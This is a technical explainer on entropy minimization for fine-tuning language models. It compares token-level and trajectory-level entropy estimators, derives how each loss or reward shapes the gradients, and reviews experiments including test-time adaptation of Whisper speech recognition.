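# Minimizing token entropy as a loss versus rewarding low trajectory entropy in language-model fine-tuning

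## What the two objectives are

Entropy minimization fine-tunes a language model to put more probability on the outputs it already favours. The training data are unlabelled prompts, with no reference answers, unit tests or human ratings. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter models this way on 35,000 mathematics prompts and 25,000 coding prompts.

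Someone with a set of prompts and a pretrained model can make the model more certain in either of two ways. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The entropy of these probabilities measures how spread out they are. Because entropy is differentiable, one can use it as a loss and lower it by gradient descent, much as in supervised fine-tuning. Alternatively, one can let the model write whole responses, score each by how confident the model was in it, and use reinforcement learning to make the high-scoring responses more likely. The literature often describes both methods in the same words, but they produce different gradients.

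### Entropy of a token, entropy of a response

Let $x$ be a prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ a response, ending with a special end-of-sequence token. An autoregressive model $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ (the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) builds the probability of the response from its next-token probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

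where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, the response log-probability $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. It is never positive, and a value closer to zero means a more probable response.

Token entropy measures the uncertainty at one position, over the whole vocabulary $V$:

$$H_t = -\sum_{j \in V} \pi_\theta(j \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \pi_\theta(j \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

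Token entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log |V|$, when all tokens are equally likely. For the Qwen2.5 models, which have a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens, the maximum is about 11.9 nats.

Trajectory entropy applies the same idea to whole responses ("trajectory" and "sequence" are both common names for a response):

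$$H(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

Trajectory entropy is an expectation over every response the model could write. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, so training code has to estimate the entropy from samples, usually in one of two ways. The trajectory-level estimator is the negative log-probability of a sampled response, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The token-level estimator is the sum of the token entropies along a sampled response, $\sum_t H_t$.

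The trajectory-level and token-level estimators both estimate the trajectory entropy. For the trajectory-level estimator, this follows from the definition. For the token-level estimator, *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that holds for any model whose trajectory entropy is finite. With the tokens up to position $t-1$ fixed, the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ over the possible next tokens is $H_t$ by definition. Averaging $H_t$ over the earlier tokens and summing over positions gives the trajectory entropy.

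Suppose, for example, that a model either writes A with probability 0.9 and stops, or writes B with probability 0.1, then one of two equally likely tokens, and stops. For the response A, the trajectory-level estimate is 0.11 nats and the token-level estimate is 0.33. For either response that begins with B, the estimates are 3.00 and 1.02. Weighted by the probability of each response, both estimates average 0.39 nats, the true trajectory entropy. The token-level estimates vary much less because they use the whole distribution at each position, including the tokens that the model did not draw. Agarwal and colleagues also give low variance as the reason the token-level estimator was popular in earlier reinforcement learning.

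### The premise that confidence tracks correctness

Lower entropy helps only if it leads to more correct answers, and the definitions don't guarantee that. A model that wrote the same wrong sentence in reply to every prompt would have a trajectory entropy of zero. Entropy minimization therefore depends on the empirical assumption that a reasonably capable model is more often right when it is confident. Agarwal and colleagues state this assumption and limit their claims to tasks where it seems to hold. They saw little benefit when they trained a Llama model on mathematics, or when the task was to predict a particular individual's values.

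Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, tested the premise that lower entropy goes with more correct answers. They proved that a drop in entropy need not raise the probability of a valid answer. They also ran sixteen open-weight models on four reasoning benchmarks and measured, at each step, the model's uncertainty about its final answer given the reasoning so far (a different quantity from both token entropy and trajectory entropy). In base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining, the correct answer did not reliably become more probable as this uncertainty fell. The link was generally stronger after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it could weaken on problems too hard for the model. The base-model result is somewhat of a problem for entropy minimization, since part of the method's appeal is that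 practitioners can apply it directly to a base model. The results don't settle whether the premise holds for any particular model, but a practitioner with even a small labeled set can check beforehand whether low-entropy responses are more often right.

The correlation between confidence and accuracy also depends on where in the response confidence is measured. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) compared several rules for selecting tokens and found the highest correlation in the last few tokens. The two estimators above sum over all positions and give the end of the response no special weight.

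The idea comes from classification, where it was first used alongside labels. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), Grandvalet and Bengio trained classifiers on a mixture of labeled and unlabeled examples. Their objective was the log-likelihood on the labeled examples minus $\lambda$ times the entropy of the predictions on the unlabeled ones. They argued that unlabeled examples carry information mainly when the classes are well separated, so that a decision boundary that gives confident predictions runs through a region with few data points. On artificial two-class data, their classifier had an average error of 14.1%, against 14.9% for a classifier that ignored the unlabeled examples. When they constructed data in which the clusters were unrelated to the classes, cross-validation on the labeled examples set $\lambda$ close to zero, which nearly removed the entropy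 term.

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) gave up that safeguard in *Tent*, which adapts an already trained image classifier to new conditions, such as noisy or blurred pictures, using the entropy of its predictions as the only objective. On a benchmark of corrupted images, its error was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for a baseline that only re-estimated the normalization statistics. Minimizing the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to put all probability on the class that is already ahead, so they optimized whole batches together and updated only the scale and shift parameters of the normalization layers, less than 1% of the model. Tent still failed on one hard transfer between two sets of digit images, where the error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. The classifier was already wrong on about seven in ten of these images before adaptation, so it did not meet the premise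 that the starting model is capable.

Later work on test-time adaptation, as this setting became known, tried to limit the same danger. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey, describes EATA, a method that adapts only on low-entropy samples because its developers found that high-entropy samples could hurt performance. The survey also describes the risk that errors accumulate as adaptation continues. The technique spread from images to speech recognition, at first with models that treat each audio frame separately, so that the entropies of the frames can be added. According to Huang and colleagues, the difficulties began with autoregressive models, in which each token depends on the ones before it, and researchers had to decide how to define the entropy of an output.

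Entropy became a stand-alone objective for language models in 2025. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) names Agarwal and colleagues as the first to study it in post-training, and credits an earlier paper on training with a single example with observing that optimizing an "entropy loss" alone can improve reasoning. However, reinforcement learning traditionally includes an entropy term to *raise* entropy, so that a policy learning from scratch keeps exploring. Agarwal and colleagues describe few-example work of this kind as entropy maximization, and report that on its own it helped at first but eventually collapsed the policy. Readers should therefore check the sign of any "entropy loss" in a paper or codebase.

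### Policy gradients, baselines and the KL penalty

Drawing a token is a discrete step, and one cannot backpropagate through it. Reinforcement learning gets around this with the policy gradient, in its simplest form the REINFORCE estimator. For a reward $R(y)$ that does not itself depend on $\theta$,

$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

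In practice, the model samples a response, the code computes its reward, and the update raises or lowers the response's log-probability in proportion to that reward. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) recommends treating the entire response as one action when the reward applies only to the finished text. Every token then receives the same weight, regardless of how much it contributed to the outcome.

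Raw rewards make for noisy updates. With a log-probability as the reward there is a further nuisance: the reward is always negative, so each sampled response would be pushed down, only some less than others. The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$. Because the probabilities of all responses sum to one, the expectation of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is zero, and a baseline that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the average gradient as it was. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples $K$ responses to the same prompt and takes as the baseline for each one the average reward of the others. The difference is the advantage:

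$$A_i = R(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R(y_j).$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that leaving out the response's own reward keeps the estimator exactly unbiased. Suppose four responses have log-probabilities of −20, −30, −30 and −40, which are used as their rewards. Their RLOO advantages are 13.3, 0, 0 and −13.3, so the update raises the probability of the most probable response and lowers that of the least probable one.

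In code this becomes a loss, $-\frac{1}{K}\sum_i A_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) specifies a stop-gradient operator on $A_i$, so the optimizer treats rewards and baselines as constants. This changes nothing when the reward comes from a unit test, because the test result has no derivative with respect to $\theta$. But an entropy or log-probability reward does have one, and the stop-gradient discards it.

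Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a close relative. It subtracts the mean reward of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R(y_i) - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

For the four responses above, this gives advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the log-probabilities had been −29, −30, −30 and −31, the GRPO advantages would have been the same, but the RLOO advantages would have been ten times smaller. GRPO therefore preserves the ranking and relative spacing of the responses to a prompt, but not the absolute size of the differences in confidence. It also clips large changes in token probabilities and divides each response's contribution by its length.

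Most implementations can add a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model at the start of training. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$. Ahmadian and colleagues subtract it from the reward, while *DeepSeekMath* adds it to the loss, with $\beta = 0.04$. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many recent reasoning setups omit the penalty.

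With an entropy reward the penalty has a peculiar effect, because the KL divergence contains the entropy of the model with a negative sign. Collecting terms, the objective $-H(\pi_\theta) - \beta\,\text{KL}$ becomes

$$-(1-\beta)\,H(\pi_\theta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)].$$

Agarwal and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, so the penalty reduces the weight on entropy by a thousandth. For any positive $\beta$ below 1, the exact optimum is still a zero-entropy model that always writes the response most probable under the reference model. A small penalty can slow training and influence where it ends up, but it does not reliably preserve diversity.

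### Two choices behind the word "token-level"

"Token-level entropy minimization" can refer to the quantity measured or to how training uses it, and these two choices are independent. The quantity can be the sum of token entropies or the response log-probability. Training can differentiate that quantity with the sampled response held fixed, or treat it as a constant that weights a policy-gradient update. The three training methods of Agarwal and colleagues cover three of the four combinations.

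| What one measures | Differentiated directly, as a loss | Constant reward in a policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropies, summed over the response | EM-FT | EM-RL-token |
| Response log-probability | ? | EM-RL-sequence |

EM-FT minimizes token entropy directly as a loss. The model samples a response, the code sums the token entropies along it, $\sum_t H_t$, and backpropagation runs through the output distribution at every position. One response per prompt is enough. Huang and colleagues put *One-shot Entropy Minimization* in the same category.

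EM-RL-token starts from the same sum. Despite its name, it gives the whole response a single reward, $-\sum_t H_t$, and the update acts only through the log-probability of the tokens in that response. EM-RL-sequence uses $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ as the reward. For both methods, Agarwal and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt and subtracted the RLOO baseline, which needs at least two responses per prompt. Other confidence measures can replace these rewards, such as self-certainty, which compares each next-token distribution with a uniform one.

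The choice between the two rewards affects which responses the training favours. Suppose that at some position the model draws a token with probability 0.5. In one response the other half of the probability is on a single alternative, and in another it is spread evenly over a thousand tokens. The log-probability of the drawn token is −0.69 in both cases, so EM-RL-sequence scores them equally. The token entropies are 0.69 and 4.15 nats, so EM-RL-token scores the first much higher. Agarwal and colleagues expect EM-RL-sequence to suit shorter problems where a few different lines of reasoning may remain possible, and EM-RL-token to suit long chains of reasoning in which the model should be nearly deterministic at each step. They offer this as an intuition and did not test it separately.

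The fourth cell would hold a method that samples a response, computes its negative log-probability and differentiates that directly, with no reward or baseline. It looks like the simplest of the four because the negative log-probability is an unbiased estimate of the trajectory entropy we want to lower. What would its gradient do to the model?

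## How the gradients differ

Minimizing the trajectory entropy estimate directly as a loss would have no effect on average, because the expected gradient of a sequence's log-probability is zero when the sequence is sampled from the model itself. An unbiased estimate of entropy can have a biased gradient, which is also why the other three combinations of entropy estimate (token or trajectory) and use (loss or reward) push a model in different directions.

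### The exact gradient of trajectory entropy

The negative log-probability of a token is called its surprisal. Token entropy is the average surprisal at a position, so the surprisal of the token that the model actually draws equals this average plus a deviation $d_t$:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = H_t + d_t.$$

For any given prefix, $d_t$ averages to zero over the possible next tokens. Summing over the response gives

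$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t H_t + \sum_t d_t.$$

The left side is the trajectory-level estimator, and the first sum on the right is the token-level one. If the responses are sampled from the model's own unmodified distribution, the deviations average zero and the two estimators agree on average. Sampling at a temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and draws likely tokens too often. The deviations then average less than zero, so the trajectory-level estimate averages below the token-level one.

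To get the gradient, Huang and colleagues write the entropy as the average of an estimator $\hat H(y)$ and apply the product rule. The parameters affect both the probability of each response and the estimate for that response, so there are two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta H(\pi_\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\hat H(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]}_{\text{policy-gradient term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \hat H(y)\right]}_{\text{direct term}}.$$

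The policy-gradient term changes how often the model generates each response, and the direct term changes the entropy estimate for a response while its tokens stay fixed.

With the token-level estimator, both terms are generally nonzero. EM-FT computes only the direct term and EM-RL-token only the policy-gradient term. With the trajectory-level estimator the direct term vanishes, for the same reason that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged:

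$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[-\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = -\sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

EM-RL-sequence therefore follows the exact gradient with its policy-gradient term alone. The fourth cell of the grid holds only the term that vanishes.

| What one measures | Differentiated directly, as a loss | Constant reward in a policy gradient |
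|---|---|---|
| Token entropies, summed over the response | EM-FT: the direct term | EM-RL-token: the policy-gradient term |
| Response log-probability | Zero on average | EM-RL-sequence: the exact gradient |

In each row, the two cells add up to the exact gradient of trajectory entropy. Huang and colleagues therefore mark EM-FT and EM-RL-token as incorrect. They are right that neither gives the full gradient of trajectory entropy, but entropy is only a proxy for correct answers, and an incomplete gradient might still train the better model.

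A two-token example shows how the updates in the fourth cell cancel out on average. Suppose a model writes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Minimizing the negative log-probability of the sampled token raises A's logit (its score before normalization) by 0.4 units when A is sampled and lowers it by 0.6 units when B is sampled. The expected change is therefore 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. This method is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own unfiltered outputs.

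The same mistake occurs in code for the KL penalty, which also averages a log-probability over the model's own samples. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found it in several open-source projects. In a toy experiment, they tried to bring one distribution over 100 options closer to another, but differentiating the sampled log-ratio made the divergence grow, probably because zero-mean noise moved the parameters at random. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics using this method, the penalty did not restrain the model at any weight.

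The gradient of a response's log-probability averages to zero only over fresh, unselected samples from the model being trained. If the code reuses a batch for several updates, the later updates train on an older model's outputs, and their expected gradient is no longer zero. It is also nonzero for responses sampled at low temperature, which come from a sharper distribution than the one being trained. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning uses the same log-probability gradient, but on responses selected by a reward function, and this selection provides the training signal. In a policy gradient, the signal comes from the weights. EM-RL-sequence multiplies each response's log-probability gradient by how improbable the response was.

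For someone reading code, the stop-gradient is the detail to check. Huang and colleagues implement the full token-level gradient by minimizing

$$\text{sg}\left(\hat H_{\text{tok}}(y)\right) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \hat H_{\text{tok}}(y),$$

where sg is the stop-gradient and $\hat H_{\text{tok}}(y) = \sum_t H_t$. Suppose a programmer leaves out the stop-gradient and uses no baseline. Backpropagation then adds $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \hat H_{\text{tok}}(y)$. The log-probability of a long response may be −100 or lower, so this extra term pushes token entropies *up*, about a hundred times as hard as the direct term pushes them down. With the trajectory-level estimator the same omission only doubles the gradient.

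### What one descent step does to the logits

The direct term acts on each next-token distribution separately, and one can work out its effect exactly. The model's last layer produces a logit $z_j$ for every token $j$ in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Raising one logit takes probability from all the other tokens:

$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial z_j} = p_k\left(\mathbb{1}[k=j] - p_j\right).$$

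Substituting this into the derivative of $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_j} = -p_j(\log p_j + 1) + p_j \sum_k p_k (\log p_k + 1) = -p_j\left(\log p_j + H\right).$$

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, write the same result as $p_j$ times the difference between the token's surprisal and the entropy. A descent step moves each logit against this derivative, so it raises the logits of tokens with below-average surprisal and lowers the rest. A token's logit therefore rises only if its probability exceeds $e^{-H}$, which is one divided by the effective number of options, $e^{H}$ (a uniform choice among $k$ tokens has $H = \log k$).

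Take three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Their entropy is 0.943 nats, which amounts to about 2.6 effective options and a threshold of 0.389. A small step has the following effects, per unit of step size:

| Probability | Change in logit | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.125 | +0.036 |
| 0.4 | +0.011 | −0.017 |
| 0.1 | −0.136 | −0.019 |

The second token's logit rises, but its probability falls because the first token's logit rises faster. A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average of all the logit changes. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) shows that this average is never negative, so every token below the threshold loses probability, while a token slightly above it may gain or lose.

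The most probable token always gains probability and the least probable one always loses it, unless the distribution is uniform. *Properties of Minimizing Entropy* (Ji, Néhale-Ezzine and Korablyov, 2021) proved both facts for descent on unnormalized probability masses instead of logits. In that setting, the order of the options never changes, and descent reduces the number of options with nonzero probability until only one remains. A softmax probability never reaches exactly zero, and the factor $p_j$ makes the gradient on a very rare token's logit tiny, so such a token loses probability mainly because the leading logits rise.

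In EM-FT, a single sampled response provides a gradient signal for every token in the vocabulary at each position, including tokens that the model did not draw. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) derives the same formula for image classes and points out that entropy minimization therefore sharpens the whole prediction and does not specifically widen the gap between the leading candidates.

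The size of EM-FT's gradient depends on how uncertain the model is. For a choice between two tokens with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the derivative of the entropy with respect to the first logit is $-p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. It is zero at an exact tie, where entropy is at its maximum. Its magnitude peaks at 0.224 when $p$ is about 0.82, then falls to 0.045 at $p = 0.99$. The gradient is therefore largest when one token is clearly more likely but the other still has substantial probability.

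A policy-gradient update to the same distribution instead raises or lowers the probability of the token that the model drew, depending on the sign of the advantage. Luo and colleagues analysed this for GRPO with rewards from checkable answers, but their calculation for a single update applies to any reward. Reinforcing a token lowers the entropy at its position only if the token is probable enough. With the three probabilities above, reinforcing the first token lowers the entropy, but reinforcing either of the other two raises it. A confident response can contain a few improbable tokens, and a reward for the whole response reinforces those as well. EM-RL may therefore increase the entropy at some positions while making the whole response more probable.

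These formulas treat the logits at each position as free parameters. In a real model, the same weights produce the logits for every position and prompt, so an update for one prefix also changes the distributions at prefixes the model did not visit. The formulas give the direction in which the logits at one position are pushed, but they don't determine how the update generalizes.

### Sharpening a choice or changing where it leads

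EM-FT sharpens the model's next-token distribution at each prefix of the sampled response. Its gradient doesn't account for how a different token would have led to different prefixes, perhaps with lower entropy. If one token is slightly more probable than the others, EM-FT raises its probability further, even when the next-token distribution after it has high entropy.

EM-RL-token has the opposite blind spot. The entropy $H_t$ depends only on the tokens before position $t$, and it is the same whichever token the model draws next. It therefore can't provide any reason to prefer one token over another at that position. Entropies at earlier positions can't either, since the model has already passed them. In expectation, what remains is

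$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \sum_{s > t} H_s\right].$$

EM-RL-token descends this gradient, which makes a token more probable when the model tends to be confident about the tokens that follow it. In practice the reward also includes the entropies up to position $t$, which contribute nothing to the expected gradient but add noise to its estimate.

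Suppose a prompt asks for a yes or no, and the model answers with one token and then always stops. The token entropy is the same for both answers, so every sampled response gets the same EM-RL-token reward. Subtracting the RLOO baseline makes every advantage zero, and the model learns nothing from the reward, no matter how uncertain it is. EM-FT, however, follows the exact gradient here because there are no later tokens for the answer to affect. It is also exact for longer outputs if early tokens don't affect later entropies, as in speech recognizers that treat each audio frame separately.

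EM-RL-sequence includes both effects because a token's own surprisal *does* depend on which token the model draws. The relevant part of its reward at position $t$ consists of the surprisals from $t$ onwards. The first of them reproduces the direct term, as one can see by averaging over the next token:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right] = \nabla_\theta H_t.$$

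The surprisals of later tokens average to those tokens' entropies, which reproduces the policy-gradient term of EM-RL-token. So EM-RL-sequence gets the sharpening effect from repeated sampling, whereas EM-FT computes it from the whole distribution at once.

Tang and Munos describe the same omission in token-level KL losses and measured its effect. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, using 7,500 mathematics prompts and four samples per gradient estimate. An estimator that accounted for each token's effect on later ones reduced the divergence between the models faster than the best token-level loss did. Subtracting a leave-one-out baseline, or removing the terms from earlier positions, sped up the reduction further. These results come from imitating a different, much larger model, where the two distributions start far apart. They show that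 a token's effect on its continuation can matter in a real language model, but not how much it matters for entropy minimization.

### An example in which the methods disagree

Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, it writes one of two equally likely tokens and stops. After B, it stops immediately. The two responses that begin with A each have probability 0.3, so B alone is the most likely full response, with probability 0.4, even though A is the more likely first token.

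The entropy at the first position is 0.673 nats. If the first token is A, which happens 60% of the time, the second position adds 0.693 nats, so the trajectory entropy is 0.673 + 0.6 × 0.693 = 1.089 nats. With B's first-step logit held fixed, the derivative of A's probability with respect to A's first-step logit is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

For the direct loss, only the first-position entropy matters. Its derivative is −0.24 × log(0.6/0.4) = −0.097. The loss falls as A's logit rises, so EM-FT favours A. For EM-RL-token, the only difference between the two branches is the additional 0.693 nats after A. The derivative is 0.24 × 0.693 = +0.166, and descent favours B. EM-RL-sequence compares the surprisals of the full responses, 1.204 for either one beginning with A and 0.916 for B. Its derivative is 0.24 × (1.204 − 0.916) = +0.069, which is the sum of the other two, and it also favours B. (Dividing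 the rewards by response length would change these values.)

The two reward methods agree here, but they need not. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.95, with everything else as before:

| Derivative with respect to A's logit | A has probability 0.6 | A has probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| EM-FT | −0.097 (favours A) | −0.140 (favours A) |
| EM-RL-token | +0.166 (favours B) | +0.033 (favours B) |
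| EM-RL-sequence | +0.069 (favours B) | −0.107 (favours A) |

EM-RL-token still favours B, although B now has a probability of only 0.05 and each of the other two responses has 0.475. This preference depends only on what follows B, however improbable B was. EM-RL-sequence switches from favouring B to favouring A when A's probability passes two thirds, the point at which all three responses are equally likely.

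In this example, lowering one kind of entropy can raise the other. If EM-FT raises A's probability from 0.6 to 0.65, the first-position entropy falls from 0.673 to 0.647 nats, but the trajectory entropy rises from 1.089 to 1.098 because the model reaches the uncertain second position more often. If EM-RL-sequence instead lowers A's probability to 0.5, the trajectory entropy falls to 1.040 while the first-position entropy rises to 0.693. With continued training, EM-FT approaches a model that always writes A and then picks at random between two tokens, since its gradient at an exact tie is zero, though in practice noise in the updates would probably break the tie. EM-RL-sequence, by contrast, approaches a model that always writes B.

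Neither endpoint is better in general. If the two tokens after A lead to different answers, B is the model's most probable answer. If they are two phrasings of the same answer, that answer has probability 0.6 and would win a majority vote over many samples. All the entropies here are computed over strings, so they count a paraphrase as a separate outcome. Agarwal and colleagues also tried a reward based on how often each final answer occurs among the samples, which would favour A in the second case. This reward requires an answer that a program can extract and compare, so they could not use it for code generation.

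### Which estimator has the lower variance

Agarwal and colleagues say the token-level estimator has low variance, and it often does. In the first A/B example, with A at 0.9, its variance is 0.043, against 0.75 for the trajectory-level estimator. In the example just above, the token-level estimator has the higher variance. Its estimates are 1.366 for responses beginning with A and 0.673 for those beginning with B, with a variance of 0.115. The trajectory-level estimates are 1.204 and 0.916, with a variance of 0.020.

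The deviations $d_t$ explain the reversal. Because the trajectory-level estimator is the token-level one plus their sum,

$$\text{Var}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \text{Var}\left[\sum_t H_t\right] + \text{Var}\left[\sum_t d_t\right] + 2\,\text{Cov}\left[\sum_t H_t, \sum_t d_t\right].$$

The second term can only add variance, but the covariance can be negative when unlikely tokens lead to confident continuations. Here, B is unlikely but ends the response, while A is likely but leads to two equally likely continuations, so the two effects partly cancel in the trajectory-level estimate. Its variance is 0.0199 = 0.1153 + 0.0395 − 0.1349, where the last term is the covariance contribution. In the earlier example, the unlikely token led to more uncertainty, so the effects reinforced each other.

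A theorem in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) seems to contradict this. The standard estimator of the KL divergence between a model and a reference model samples a response from the model and takes the log of the ratio of its probabilities under the two models. The paper's estimator keeps the sampled prefixes but replaces each token's log-ratio with the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. Replacing a random quantity with its conditional average is called Rao–Blackwellization. The token-level entropy estimator likewise replaces each token's surprisal with its conditional average, the entropy of the next-token distribution.

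Their theorem states that, if the KL divergence is finite, the new estimator is unbiased and its variance never exceeds that of the standard estimator, provided both variances are finite. The classical Rao–Blackwell inequality guarantees the variance bound for each position alone, but the variance of the total over a response also depends on covariances between positions. The proof introduces an independent copy of the response for every position and later treats these copies as a single response, which is not valid when the positions are correlated.

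A counterexample shows that the second part does not hold in general. Suppose the model above writes A with probability 0.6, and the reference model writes A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25. After A, the reference model writes one of four equally likely tokens, two of which are the ones the model uses. Every response the model can write is then 1.6 times as probable under the model as under the reference (0.3 against 0.1875 for each response starting with A, and 0.4 against 0.25 for B). The standard estimator therefore always returns log 1.6 = 0.470, with zero variance. The Rao–Blackwellized estimator returns 0.747 after A and 0.054 after B, which gives the correct average of 0.470 but a variance of 0.115.

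Amini and colleagues' estimator may still usually reduce variance. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, to write positive film reviews, and drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. With one sample per estimate, both estimators averaged 6.76, but the standard deviation was 0.16 for the standard estimator and 0.11 for theirs, which roughly halves the variance. This is good evidence for that model and task. For entropy on long chains of reasoning, a practitioner can compute both estimates from the same sampled responses and compare their variances.

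Training depends on the variance of the gradient, which can differ from the variance of the entropy estimate that produces it. In the example with A at 0.6, EM-FT gives the same derivative at the first position, −0.097, whichever response the model samples. EM-RL-sequence without a baseline gives +0.482 after an A and −0.550 after a B. These average to +0.069 with a standard deviation of 0.505, more than seven times the average. Subtracting the true average surprisal as a baseline reduces the standard deviation to 0.028. With the corresponding baseline, the full token-level gradient has a standard deviation of 0.068 at this logit. A single sample is therefore nearly useless for the reward methods without a baseline, while EM-FT can work with a single sample.

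### A test on speech recognition

Huang and colleagues tested the gradients on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, which writes a transcription token by token. They adapted the model separately to each recording in ten steps. At each step, the model generated 16 random transcriptions, and they updated only the scale and shift parameters of its normalization layers to lower the entropy. After the tenth step, they generated the final transcription by choosing the most probable token at each position, then reset the model. They chose the training settings on a different speech collection and used the same settings in every test.

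The experiments compared the trajectory-level policy gradient, which corresponds to EM-RL-sequence, with the full token-level gradient, which adds the EM-FT and EM-RL-token terms. Both used a leave-one-out baseline. They were also compared with the direct loss on one greedy transcription, the usual approach in earlier speech work. Performance was measured by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcription. The noise test added ten kinds of background sound to English recordings, the accent test used non-native English speakers with six first languages, and the third test covered seven languages other than English.

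| Average word error rate (%) | Unadapted | Direct loss, greedy | Trajectory-level | Full token-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background noise | 22.53 | 21.91 | 21.34 | 20.77 |
| Non-native accents | 19.35 | 18.77 | 17.68 | 17.05 |
| Other languages | 24.58 | 24.08 | 24.17 | 24.07 |

On noisy and accented speech, both exact gradients beat the direct loss, and the full token-level gradient did best. In the other languages, the three methods performed about equally. The advantage also varied with model size. On recordings with Gaussian noise, the largest Whisper model had an error rate of 8.54% without adaptation, 8.21% with the direct loss, 8.50% with the trajectory-level gradient and 7.86% with the full token-level gradient. The trajectory-level method hardly helped there, even though it follows the exact gradient on average.

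Huang and colleagues suggest that token-level entropy works better than log-probability in this task because most transcription errors affect single tokens and the full distribution at a position contains information about the alternatives. The table alone can't show that the missing gradient term caused the difference from the direct loss, since the greedy method also used one transcription instead of 16 and chose it differently.

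An ablation on three of the test conditions (Gaussian noise, Spanish accents and Polish) gives a cleaner comparison. It tested the direct term alone, the policy-gradient term alone and the sum of both, each with 1, 4, 16 and 64 random transcriptions per step. With several transcriptions, the policy-gradient term and the sum both outperformed the direct term, and the sum was generally best. With a single transcription, the direct term outperformed both. Its results hardly changed as the number of transcriptions increased, whereas the other two improved considerably.

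In the one-sample result, the reward methods lacked both a second sample and the leave-one-out baseline that depends on it. The example above shows how much noise a missing baseline can add. A baseline from another source, such as a running average of past rewards, might have narrowed the gap, but the ablation didn't include one.

The lowest error rates came from a deliberately biased version, which replaced the random samples with the top 16 candidates from a beam search. Beam search keeps several partial transcriptions at each step and looks for the most probable complete one. The average error under noise fell to 19.15%, a larger improvement than any from completing the gradient. Huang and colleagues also report results for an unadapted model with beam search in six conditions. In four of them, it made fewer errors than the model adapted with the full token-level gradient on random samples.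 On Polish, for example, the error rates were 22.08% and 24.84%, respectively. A better search for probable transcriptions may therefore have been enough to achieve some of the improvement from entropy minimization in these tests.

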